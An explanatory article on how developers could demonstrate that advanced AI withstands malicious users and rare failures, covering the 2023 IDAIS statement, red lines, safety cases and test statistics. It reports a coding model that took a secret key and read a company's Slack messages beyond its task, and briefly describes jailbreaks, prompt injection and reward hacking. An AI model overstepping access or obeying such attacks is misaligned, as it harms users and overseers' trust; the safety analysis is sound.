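# Robustness of advanced AI to malicious actors and rare failures: what demonstrating it would involve

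## What did the 2023 statement demand, and what do its terms mean?

In artificial intelligence, robustness is a system's capacity to keep behaving acceptably even when its inputs are unusual or chosen to make it fail. It became an urgent concern once companies had released general-purpose systems, first chatbots and later agents that act on a user's behalf, to hundreds of millions of people. With that many users, even a very rare fault will affect someone, and some users want the system to do harm. In October 2023, a group of Chinese and Western scientists declared in one sentence of a joint statement that advanced AI must withstand both rare faults and malicious users. It is harder for a developer to show that a system can do this, and researchers have proposed methods ranging from statistical testing and hired attackers to mathematical proof.

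### The meeting at Ditchley Park

The scientists met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS). A footnote in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the meeting to 18–20 October 2023. The participants released their statement on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The conveners were Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, ran the event with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Ditchley Foundation. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) says the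 event was meant to build a shared understanding of the risks and to inform talks between governments.

Diplomats call this kind of meeting "track II", meaning talks between people who do not negotiate for their governments. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) used research on such talks to advise organisers of AI meetings, and Heide also signed the Ditchley statement. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024) likened the series to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War worked on nuclear arms control. The comparison is flattering, but it is roughly right about legal standing, because the Ditchley statement bound no one. Most of its nineteen signatories were academics.

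CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) carries the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories warned that malicious people could misuse the most capable models in the near term, because their safety filters were "easily bypassed", and that later systems could escape human control. They asked governments to require developers to register any model above a certain level of capability, including copies of open-source models, and to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Governments would also require independent audits of each frontier model's safety and information security, and developers would give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave. Governments would define "red lines", things no AI system may do, and require any system that crossed one to be shut down immediately, along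 with all its copies. The signatories wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

### What the sentence leaves open

The sentence on robustness comes late in the statement, in a paragraph about research still to be done. The signatories wrote that advanced systems must be "demonstrably aligned" with their designer's intent and with appropriate norms and values, and that they "must also be robust against both malicious actors and rare failure modes." The next sentence is about human control. The statement does not define these terms or give a frequency below which a failure no longer counts. It also does not specify how capable an attacker the system must withstand, although malicious actors range from teenagers to state weapons programmes.

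The signatories also did not say who must show robustness, or to whom. They were explicit about this elsewhere, saying that developers should "demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the red lines, before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training too. The robustness sentence mentions neither demonstration nor regulators. The sentence before it says that systems must be "demonstrably" aligned. On a generous reading, the word "also" in the robustness sentence could mean that "demonstrably" applies to robustness too, and the signatories may well have meant that. In comments that went further than the text, Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying, and Russell added that those who cannot do so "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

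The Chinese version does not settle the point, but its wording differs from the English. Its robustness sentence has "malicious attacks" instead of "malicious actors". This is narrower, because someone who asks a model for help with a crime and gets it is a malicious actor but has not attacked anything. The Chinese also uses a word closer to "clearly" where the English has "demonstrably". It is firmer on the red lines, since developers *must* prove to the regulator that their systems will not cross them in order to win its approval, while the English has "should".

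A duty to demonstrate robustness does arise from the red lines, which the Ditchley signatories did not specify. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the second dialogue in Beijing that March, specified them. Under it, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or ability to do any of these. The participants put the onus on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross these lines, and suggested doing so through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

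If a model refuses every plain request for help with a nerve agent but gives real help when the request is cleverly worded, it has crossed the line on weapons. So a developer cannot show that the line will hold without showing that the model withstands malicious people, at least on this subject. The same reasoning applies to rare failures, because "will not" rules out even one lapse in a million conversations. But a medical assistant that gives a fatally wrong dose once in a million answers crosses none of the five lines, so the Beijing text does not require its developer to show that such errors won't happen.

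### The Venice framework

The third dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024, focused on enforcing the Beijing lines, according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Participants proposed a "Safety Assurance Framework", which comes closest to supplying the duty that the 2023 sentence lacks.

The framework in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) starts from early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model might cross a red line or come close. Limited testing is enough for models below these thresholds. The developer of a more capable model would have to submit a high-confidence safety case, because testing can alert people to risks but gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence,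 that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The Venice participants wanted the developer's case to be a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Independent auditors would get enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims, and states could forbid further training or deployment until independent experts had approved the case.

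AI systems increasingly interact with one another as well as with people, and the participants expected these interactions to create risks that no one could predict beforehand. They therefore asked for monitoring after deployment, with continuous automated assessment of the model's behaviour and central databases of incidents. Automatic run-time checks would test whether the assumptions of the safety case still held, and would shut the model down safely if someone ran it in an environment the case did not cover.

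The word "robust" does not occur in any of this, but an argument that a system is safe would convince few scientists if it left out hostile users or rare faults. How strict the demand is depends a little on the version. The wording that Gardels printed omits the word "quantitative" and requires the safety case to show that the design "achieves a low probability of harm". This makes explicit that some risk will remain, which the 2023 wording, "must be robust", does not. The participants also wrote that the science needed to control and safeguard such systems did not yet exist. IDAIS reports that a further dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, repeated the call for safety assurance from developers, this time with AI systems that deceive their makers as the main worry.

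### The terms, with one example

Most of the definitions can be illustrated with an imaginary chat assistant that answers household and school questions about chemistry. Its worst possible answer would lead somebody to produce a poisonous gas.

Two recent reference works define robustness in almost the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), whose steering committee includes all four Ditchley convenors, calls a system robust if it continues to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and "adversarial" ones designed to make it fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "safely" instead of "as intended". The definitions differ only when the designer intends something bad, and "acceptably" can stand for both terms. Reliability is more modest,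 requiring only that the system perform its function consistently under the conditions it was designed for. The chemistry assistant is reliable if it handles ordinary homework well every day. To be robust, it must also cope with a blurred photograph of a cleaning bottle and with a user who is trying to trick it.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as asking an assistant how to gas a neighbour. It doesn't have to involve tricking the system. Casper and Mindermann point out that people can split some harmful tasks into parts that are each harmless alone, so a model might answer every question acceptably and still help someone do the harmful task.

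A rare failure mode is a way of failing that occurs so seldom that ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. For example, someone with no bad intentions might describe a stubborn stain in an odd way, and an AI assistant might recommend mixing bleach with an ammonia cleaner, which gives off toxic fumes. The failure may be rare because hardly anyone phrases the question that way. It may also be rare because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even a common question can get thousands of sound answers and then a dangerous one.

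Many such failures come from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system receives in training or testing and those it receives in use. For example, the assistant's testers might write tidy questions in English, while the public sends misspelled ones in Tagalog. Distribution shift can also cause frequent failures. If the company launches the assistant in a country whose cleaning products it has never encountered, it may give wrong answers every day.

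A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help. A company can train the model to refuse certain requests, run a second program that reads its answers and blocks dangerous ones, or ban the accounts of people who keep asking for such help. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets the model to give the help its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a user might ask for a dangerous recipe as lines for a chemist in a play. The 2023 complaint that filters are easily bypassed still applied in July 2026, when Casper and Mindermann described frontier systems as persistently vulnerable to jailbreaks. They cited a 2025 study that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 models then in commercial use.

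Companies look for these weaknesses with a red team, which is a group of people or programs that attack a system so that its defenders can find the flaws before real attackers do. Before launch, the assistant's maker might pay a few chemists and some people who habitually bend rules to try to get the recipe out of it by any means.

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that a system meets a stated requirement. Outsiders have no assurance if the company merely announces that its assistant is safe, but they have some once an auditor has rerun the tests, read the red team's logs and reached the same conclusion. Casper and Mindermann use the word for the process of reaching that confidence, which they divide into verification, checking whether the system meets its specification, and validation, checking whether the specification was the right one. If a filter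 blocks every gas on the company's list but the list omits a gas it should include, the filter passes verification but fails validation.

### Chance failures and sought failures

The 2023 statement groups malicious actors with rare failure modes, but they are different problems, and demonstrating robustness to each would need a different kind of evidence.

For accidents, let *q(x)* be the share of ordinary traffic made up by a particular query *x*, and *h(x)* the chance that the system answers *x* harmfully, which researchers call its elicitation probability. The rate of accidental harm per query is the sum of *q(x)* × *h(x)* over all possible queries, so a harmful answer to a question nobody asks adds nothing. The expected number of accidents is this rate multiplied by the number of queries. If the chemistry assistant gives its bleach-and-ammonia advice once in 100 million queries and handles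 50 million a day, somebody receives that advice every two days on average.

An attacker will type the request about the play on purpose as soon as they think of it, even if ordinary people never do, so *q(x)* no longer matters. The risk now depends on whether any query yields the harmful answer and how hard that query is to find. Even a small *h(x)* may be enough. A query that works once in a thousand tries needs about a thousand tries on average, which a script can easily make, although the attacker still has to recognise the right answer among the refusals and the nonsense. The effort of finding the query can also suddenly fall to almost zero, because one person can do the searching and post the result for everyone else. And if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, an attacker can skip the search and retrain the model to stop refusing.

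A repair can therefore largely solve one problem and barely affect the other. Suppose a hundred phrasings, all equally common, set off the bleach-and-ammonia advice, and the developer fixes ninety-nine of them. Accidents drop by 99 percent, from one every two days to one every 200 days. An attacker may need longer to find the remaining phrasing, but it works as well as before. Conversely, a developer who blocks an elaborate jailbreak that no ordinary user would type hinders attackers but prevents no accidents.

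Malicious attacks and rare failures sometimes overlap. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an innocent user's AI agent reads and follows them. Because the attacker chooses the input, the frequency of such text in ordinary web pages is a poor guide to the danger. Accidents can also lead to attacks. If a user stumbles on a strange answer and posts it online, an attacker no longer has to search for that failure.

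Good average performance is not enough to answer either question. Suppose the chemistry assistant takes an exam of 10,000 questions drawn at random from its ordinary traffic. If it fails on one question in 100 million, the chance that the exam turns up even one failure is about one in 10,000. The assistant will almost certainly score 100 percent, as it would if the fault did not exist. The score is even weaker evidence of robustness against an attacker, because the exam contains ordinary users' questions and the attacker will ask a different one.

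## How rare must a failure be, and how much testing would show it?

A test of 10,000 questions will almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in 100 million answers. How many questions a test needs depends on how rare the failure must be, which depends on deployment scale, the number of queries a system handles in real use.

Suppose a system answers harmfully once in a billion queries and handles a billion queries a day. On average, it gives one harmful answer a day. If each query is independent of the rest, the chance of a day with no harmful answers is (1 − 10⁻⁹) raised to the billionth power, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. Over a week, that chance exceeds 99.9 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of getting through a whole year without a harmful answer, the system would need a failure rate of about one in 7 trillion.

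Whether one failure a day is too many depends on the harm it does. Misstating the capital of Australia once a day would not justify withdrawing a product, but recommending a fatal drug dose once a day could.

### Targets that follow severity

In older industries, the tolerated failure rate depends on how much damage a failure would do. Aviation regulators set their strictest limit for "catastrophic failure conditions", which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. No such failure should occur across the working lives of all the aeroplanes of a given type. According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), the aeroplanes of a modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights in total, averaging about 90 minutes each, so critical failures can occur no more than about once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini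 (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10 percent chance of one such failure in 30 years. They thought the requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems and each adds its own risk.

A nuclear reactor's protection system acts only when something goes wrong and the reactor must be shut down, so engineers state its reliability target per demand instead of per hour. The target was one failure in 10 million demands for Sizewell B, a British power station, and one in a billion for a later British design, the UK EPR. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) were discouraged that the requirement had become a hundred times stricter without matching progress in ways to check that it is met.

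The same failure rate per demand can mean very different failure rates over time. One failure in a billion demands means one failure in a billion years for a reactor protection system that is called on once a year, but one failure a day for a system that answers a billion queries a day.

Driverless cars have the clearest targets of any AI system, because human drivers provide a baseline. Americans have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so cars ten times safer would have about one. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would settle for this. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said a ten-to-one improvement was "nowhere near good enough" and that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the present toll, would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that driverless cars should have to be 100 or even 1,000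 times safer than human drivers.

For AI in general the numbers are much more tentative. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "weak" assurance as good for failure rates around one in a thousand, "modest" for one in a million and "strong" for one in a billion. For artificial general intelligence that might threaten human existence, they suggest "exceptional" assurance, such as one in a trillion. They call these figures speculative and say the real values would depend on how many systems people deploy, how they use them and what harm could follow. They don't give a unit for the last figure. For a system answering 40 million queries an hour, a limit of one failure per trillion queries would allow 40 million times as many failures as a limit of one per trillion hours.

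### The rule of three

If each independent test has probability *p* of failing, the probability that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* passes, a tester conventionally rules out any *p* that would make this probability less than 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so the largest *p* not ruled out is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure is rarer than one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion tests without a failure.

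Here, 95 percent confidence means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a run this long would be free of failures at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent chance of lying below the bound.

A test that allows a failure needs more trials. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (Wilson and Farrow, 2019) describes a demonstration test as a number of trials and a maximum number of failures allowed. If the plan allows one failure, the tester has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none. Writing *m* for *n* × *p*, the condition becomes e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*) = 0.05, which gives *m* = 4.74. The number of trials required rises from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p* with one failure allowed, and to 6.3/*p* with two.

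The tester should choose the plan beforehand. Someone who plans for 3/*p* trials without a failure, sees one failure and only then extends the test to 4.7/*p* trials has had two chances to pass. A system with a failure rate of exactly *p* would then pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, no failures | Tests needed, one failure | Time for the clean run at 1,000 tests a second |
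|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 3 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 35 days |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 95 years |

### Why engineers gave up on testing alone

Software engineers faced the failure rates at the bottom of this table decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA, with flight control in mind, considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. With one copy on test, the expected wait for a failure is 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and they noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

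Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, the "reliability growth model". Testers usually repair a program each time it fails, and the model fits a trend to the improving failure rates and extrapolates. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. But a controller that processes ten inputs a second needs a failure rate below about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input to meet the mission target. Extending the trend to that rate, Butler and Finelli found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All these figures assume that the trend continues perfectly.

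They did find an exception, a system that receives only one input a day in service but can be tested at a tenth of a second per input. The expected test then takes 1.3 years. They set this case aside because real-time systems are not like that. A language model is perhaps closer to the exception than a flight controller is, since a developer can run many copies at once and ask questions faster than any one user would. But they also observed that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it, and that is a serious problem for free-form text.

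Littlewood and Strigini calculated how likely a system is to keep running without failure, given how long it has already done so. They treated failures as random events at a constant unknown rate and assumed the observer had no prior opinion about that rate. After *t₀* hours without failure, the chance of another *t* hours without failure is then *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about a 9 percent chance of running for another 10,000. An observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before the chance of another billion was even.

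Repairs help less and less as testing goes on, because testing finds the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A developer's good record also adds only a little confidence. If all *n* products made with a method have been reliable enough, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will be too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will not be reliable enough.

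Airliners still fly safely, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain that regulators do not rely on testing alone. Engineers examine the design and construction until they have good reason to think that few or no faults remain, and a feasible amount of testing then supports that judgement. Littlewood and Strigini were less satisfied. The aviation limit, as they quoted it in 1993, excluded software faults. In 2011 they summed up DO-178B, then the guidance for certifying airborne software, as demanding a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody could prove it, and accepting some other, insufficient method, though some people told them this was a caricature. Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level but also states that it is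 hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

People have often cited the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which testing is useless. Littlewood and Strigini denied having set one. The limit depends on the system and the budget, and it changes over time. By 2011, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt had become whether the equipment that ran the tests and checked the results could be trusted.

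### Driverless cars as a worked case

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars, with miles in place of tests. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from the American policy research organisation RAND, used this figure for the distance a driverless car would have to cover to prove with 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as a human. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), also from RAND, estimated that the fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the necessary distances, and concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale. At the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles.

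Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost exactly that distance. The company, which runs robotaxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. By Waymo's count, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse (55 fewer) and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag went off (357 fewer).

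The claim about serious injuries is well supported. A 95 percent reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, implies about three crashes for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers. A count as small as three could be low by chance, but its 95 percent upper limit is only about eight, or 14 percent of the human figure. Errors in the human benchmark would have to be very large to reverse the result. The airbag figures are based on larger counts, with about 78 crashes against an expected 435.

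A low death rate is harder to demonstrate. The 275 million miles must be free of fatalities, but Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category combines deaths with serious injuries, so it cannot show whether anyone died. One death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. The benchmark is also a national average that includes country roads and motorways. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so their record is weak evidence of how they would perform on a snowy rural highway.

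Showing that the cars are ten times safer than human drivers, measured by deaths, would take 2.75 billion miles without a fatality. The fleet had passed 220 million miles in March 2026 and 270 million in June, so at that pace it would need about 12 more years. Showing a hundredfold improvement, the sort of target Bloomfield and Rushby had in mind, would take well over a century. Fleets grow, which would shorten both times.

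Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion still holds too. Waymo gathered this evidence largely by carrying the public, so it shows how safe the cars were after their release, and nobody could have had it before then.

### What has to be true for the formula to work

The rule of three holds only under conditions that AI developers' tests rarely meet in full. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that testers must draw tests at random from the "operational profile", the pattern of inputs the system will actually receive, and that using the system haphazardly does not achieve this. A product's reliability also depends on where it is used. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of operating systems, which can be much more reliable at one site than at another. For the same reason, the rule's bound on the failure rate does not apply under attack, because attackers choose inputs that ordinary users never send.

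The tests must also be independent. Failures often cluster, as when a sudden change in driving conditions leads a car to make one mistake after another. Suppose a tester builds three billion questions by rewording each of three million originals a thousand times, and the system gets either all the rewordings of a question right or all of them wrong. Then the tester has in effect run only three million tests, and the bound is one in a million instead of one in a billion.

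The system must stay the same throughout testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that the tests behind a reliability claim be run on the version of the software that the claim covers. Strictly speaking, even a repair means that testing must start again, because the repair may introduce a fault worse than the old one.

Testing also depends on detecting the failures that occur. If an automatic grader catches only one harmful answer in ten, a clean run of three billion tests supports an upper bound of one in 100 million on the failure rate. If the grader cannot detect a certain kind of harm, the run supports no bound on that kind. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in a million will produce about 3,000 false alarms in three billion tests, and a person has to check each of them before anyone can call the run clean.

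### Starting from what the assessor already believes

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian statistics takes into account what was known before the test. An assessor starts with a "prior", which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. But a test with few or no failures contains little information, so the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and hardly anyone can justify that shape in detail.

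Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a way round this. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the design goal has been met". Many priors fit that statement, and CBI uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied CBI to RAND's example. Their assessor is 90 percent confident, before any road testing, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, perhaps because simple conventional safety systems stand behind the learned ones. Call that confidence θ, the design goal ε and the human death rate *p*. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90 percent exactly at the goal and the other 10 percent just above the human rate. After *n* miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as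 a human is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

This is easier to follow as odds. An assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence in the car has odds of nine to one in its favour, and 95 percent confidence is nineteen to one. The clean miles only have to improve the odds by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. Most of the confidence behind that figure was therefore there before the testing began. An assessor who starts with 10 percent confidence has odds of nine to one against the car. Those odds have to improve by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. RAND's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

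The method is strict in other ways. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim of a failure rate lower than the design goal, because the assessor never stated a belief about any lower rate. A single death also greatly increases the miles needed. To claim a rate of about 4 deaths per billion miles after one death, the assessor with 90 percent prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, while a Bayesian who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion.

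Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much driving is needed to assess an update. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and the company replaces its software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99 percent certainty it needs 19 million, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor strongly believed that the old version met its design goal but believes less strongly that the new one is no worse. The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city.

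Poor failure records can make an assessor more confident than is justified. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether a driverless car's planned manoeuvre should go ahead, and which can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. In their example, the monitor runs without failure until the assessor reaches 95 percent confidence, then fails once. Suppose the log shows which kind of failure occurred, and the assessor's stated beliefs allow that a good monitor might never fail in that way. Conservative confidence then drops to zero, and no finite run without failures can restore it, because a sceptic can argue that good monitors make only the other kind of mistake and so this one cannot be good. If the log records only "a failure", the sceptic cannot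 argue this and a finite run is enough, so the assessor with less information ends up more confident. A finite run is also enough with the more detailed log if there is evidence that both kinds of failure have at least some tiny probability, such as 10⁻¹⁵.

### When more successes stop helping

The rule of three, under which every clean test tightens the bound a little, assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, added an assessor's doubt about this assumption to CBI and found that, for a system nobody believes to be perfect, confidence rises with successive clean tests, peaks and then falls.

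In one of their examples, an assessor is 75 percent sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and needs to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Suppose the assessor also allows a 1 percent chance that the tests all pass or fail together, perhaps because the test generator produces only easy cases. Under the least favourable assumptions consistent with these beliefs, confidence that the system meets the target rises from 75 percent to about 97.5 percent after 55,000 tests without a failure, but falls to 34 percent after 500,000. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has less than a 1 percent chance of passing that many tests, while easy tests would keep producing passes, so the assessor should by then suspect the tests.

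Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion they support. In another of their calculations, 100,000 tests without a failure supported a 99 percent confidence bound of about one failure in 21,000 if the assessor was certain the tests were independent. If the assessor began with a 0.35 percent doubt about independence, the bound was one in ten.

Systems simple enough to be faultless do not show this decline in confidence, because a faultless system would pass every test. A reactor's protection software may be that simple. If an assessor is 70 percent sure that it contains no faults and sees a 5 percent chance that the tests pass or fail together, confidence never falls, but it levels off at about 93 percent. Salako and Zhao do not make this exception for driverless cars, whose machine-learning software nobody can expect to be faultless.

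Oddly, a few failures can help the assessor. If a test produces both a failure and many successes, its cases cannot all pass or fail together, so later successes count as evidence again and confidence can eventually approach certainty, though this takes far more testing. Salako and Zhao advise gathering evidence that rules out the suspicious explanations, for instance by checking the test generator and the grader, before spending money on a long run.

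### Releasing a system in stages

Developers may not need all the evidence when a system first enters service. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called bootstrapping, in which each period of safe operation helps justify the next, larger one. If an assessor is 95 percent confident from examining the design that a system has no faults, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) lets them use *n* failure-free hours as good grounds for expecting another 10*n*. An aircraft type may need a billion failure-free hours over its lifetime, but only about 100,000 in its first year, when few aircraft are flying. Ten thousand hours of failure-free testing would be enough to justify that year, and the first year's operation would then help justify the second.

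The safety engineer Philip Koopman has criticised bootstrapping where it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, and pointed out that early users carry more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early users face more risk, but argue that it is tolerable at every stage if the initial confidence is justified. That is hard to achieve for AI, because the 95 percent confidence comes from understanding how the system works inside, which they consider infeasible at present for machine learning. Without that confidence, a developer is left with Littlewood and Strigini's result that a clean month of operation gives a 50 percent chance that the next month will be clean. If twice as many people use the system in the second month, the chance is one in three.

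## Why do tests of AI models miss rare failures?

Most tests of language models have hundreds or thousands of questions, far fewer than the three billion representative, failure-free trials needed to rule out a one-in-a-billion failure. Evaluators also often choose questions for their difficulty, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Bigger tests would help find some faults, but no number of questions would reveal others.

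### Scores that measure a model at its best

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, mostly count how many hard problems a model can solve. Some count a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, a score called pass@*k*. A stricter score, pass^*k*, requires all *k* attempts to succeed. With four attempts, a model that solves each problem half the time scores about 94 percent on pass@*k* and 6 percent on pass^*k*. Pass@*k* may be useful for choosing a research assistant, but anyone worried about failures needs pass^*k*.

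*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google published in November, is a benchmark built around the stricter kind of score. It has 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers started with elementary mistakes by AI models that people had shared on social media, identified the skills involved, and wrote new questions for each. A question qualified only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and startling for a leading model to get wrong. The exam groups its questions into families of four close variants.

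The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86 percent, and the weakest of the five scored 80.5 percent. All five scored 100 percent when one success was enough, so they were able to solve the problems but did not do so reliably. Perception errors, such as misreading a picture, made up 73 percent of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text.

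Independent errors can produce a drop of that size, since a model with a 97 percent chance of being right on each try gets four in a row right 89 percent of the time. The 14 percent figure is not the failure rate in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the past six months, so the remaining errors may soon disappear too. But a perfect score would still provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if the 544 questions were a random sample of real use, answering each correctly once would rule out only failures more common than about one in 180.

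### Real traffic and long tasks

Each question in the exam calls for a single answer, but companies increasingly deploy models as agents that open files, run commands and send messages. An agent may take hundreds or thousands of steps to finish one job, and any step can go wrong.

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *r*, independently of the other steps, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *rⁿ*. An agent that gets 999 steps in 1,000 right will finish a ten-step task without a mistake 99 percent of the time, but a 1,000-step task only 37 percent of the time. With one mistake in 10,000 steps, it finishes the longer task 90 percent of the time. To reach 99 percent, it can make only one mistake in 100,000 steps. A test of 544 single steps has about a 5 percent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 steps, although that fault would cause nearly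 a tenth of the 1,000-step tasks to fail.

The formula overestimates the risk of failure when agents notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that errs once in 1,000 steps but repairs nine errors in ten does as well as one that errs once in 10,000 steps and repairs none. But an agent can't take back an email or restore files that had no backup, and an unnoticed early mistake can make later ones more likely. Evaluators therefore need long tests as well as many short ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) takes a step in this direction by linking tasks into chains, using chain length as a proxy for longer agent work.

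Developers can also bring the test closer to real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes a rehearsal based on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to coding agents. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation unchanged and had the new model produce the next turn, while another model imitated the computer system's responses. An automatic monitor flagged 34 turns, about one in 1,600, for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one, a user had asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages.

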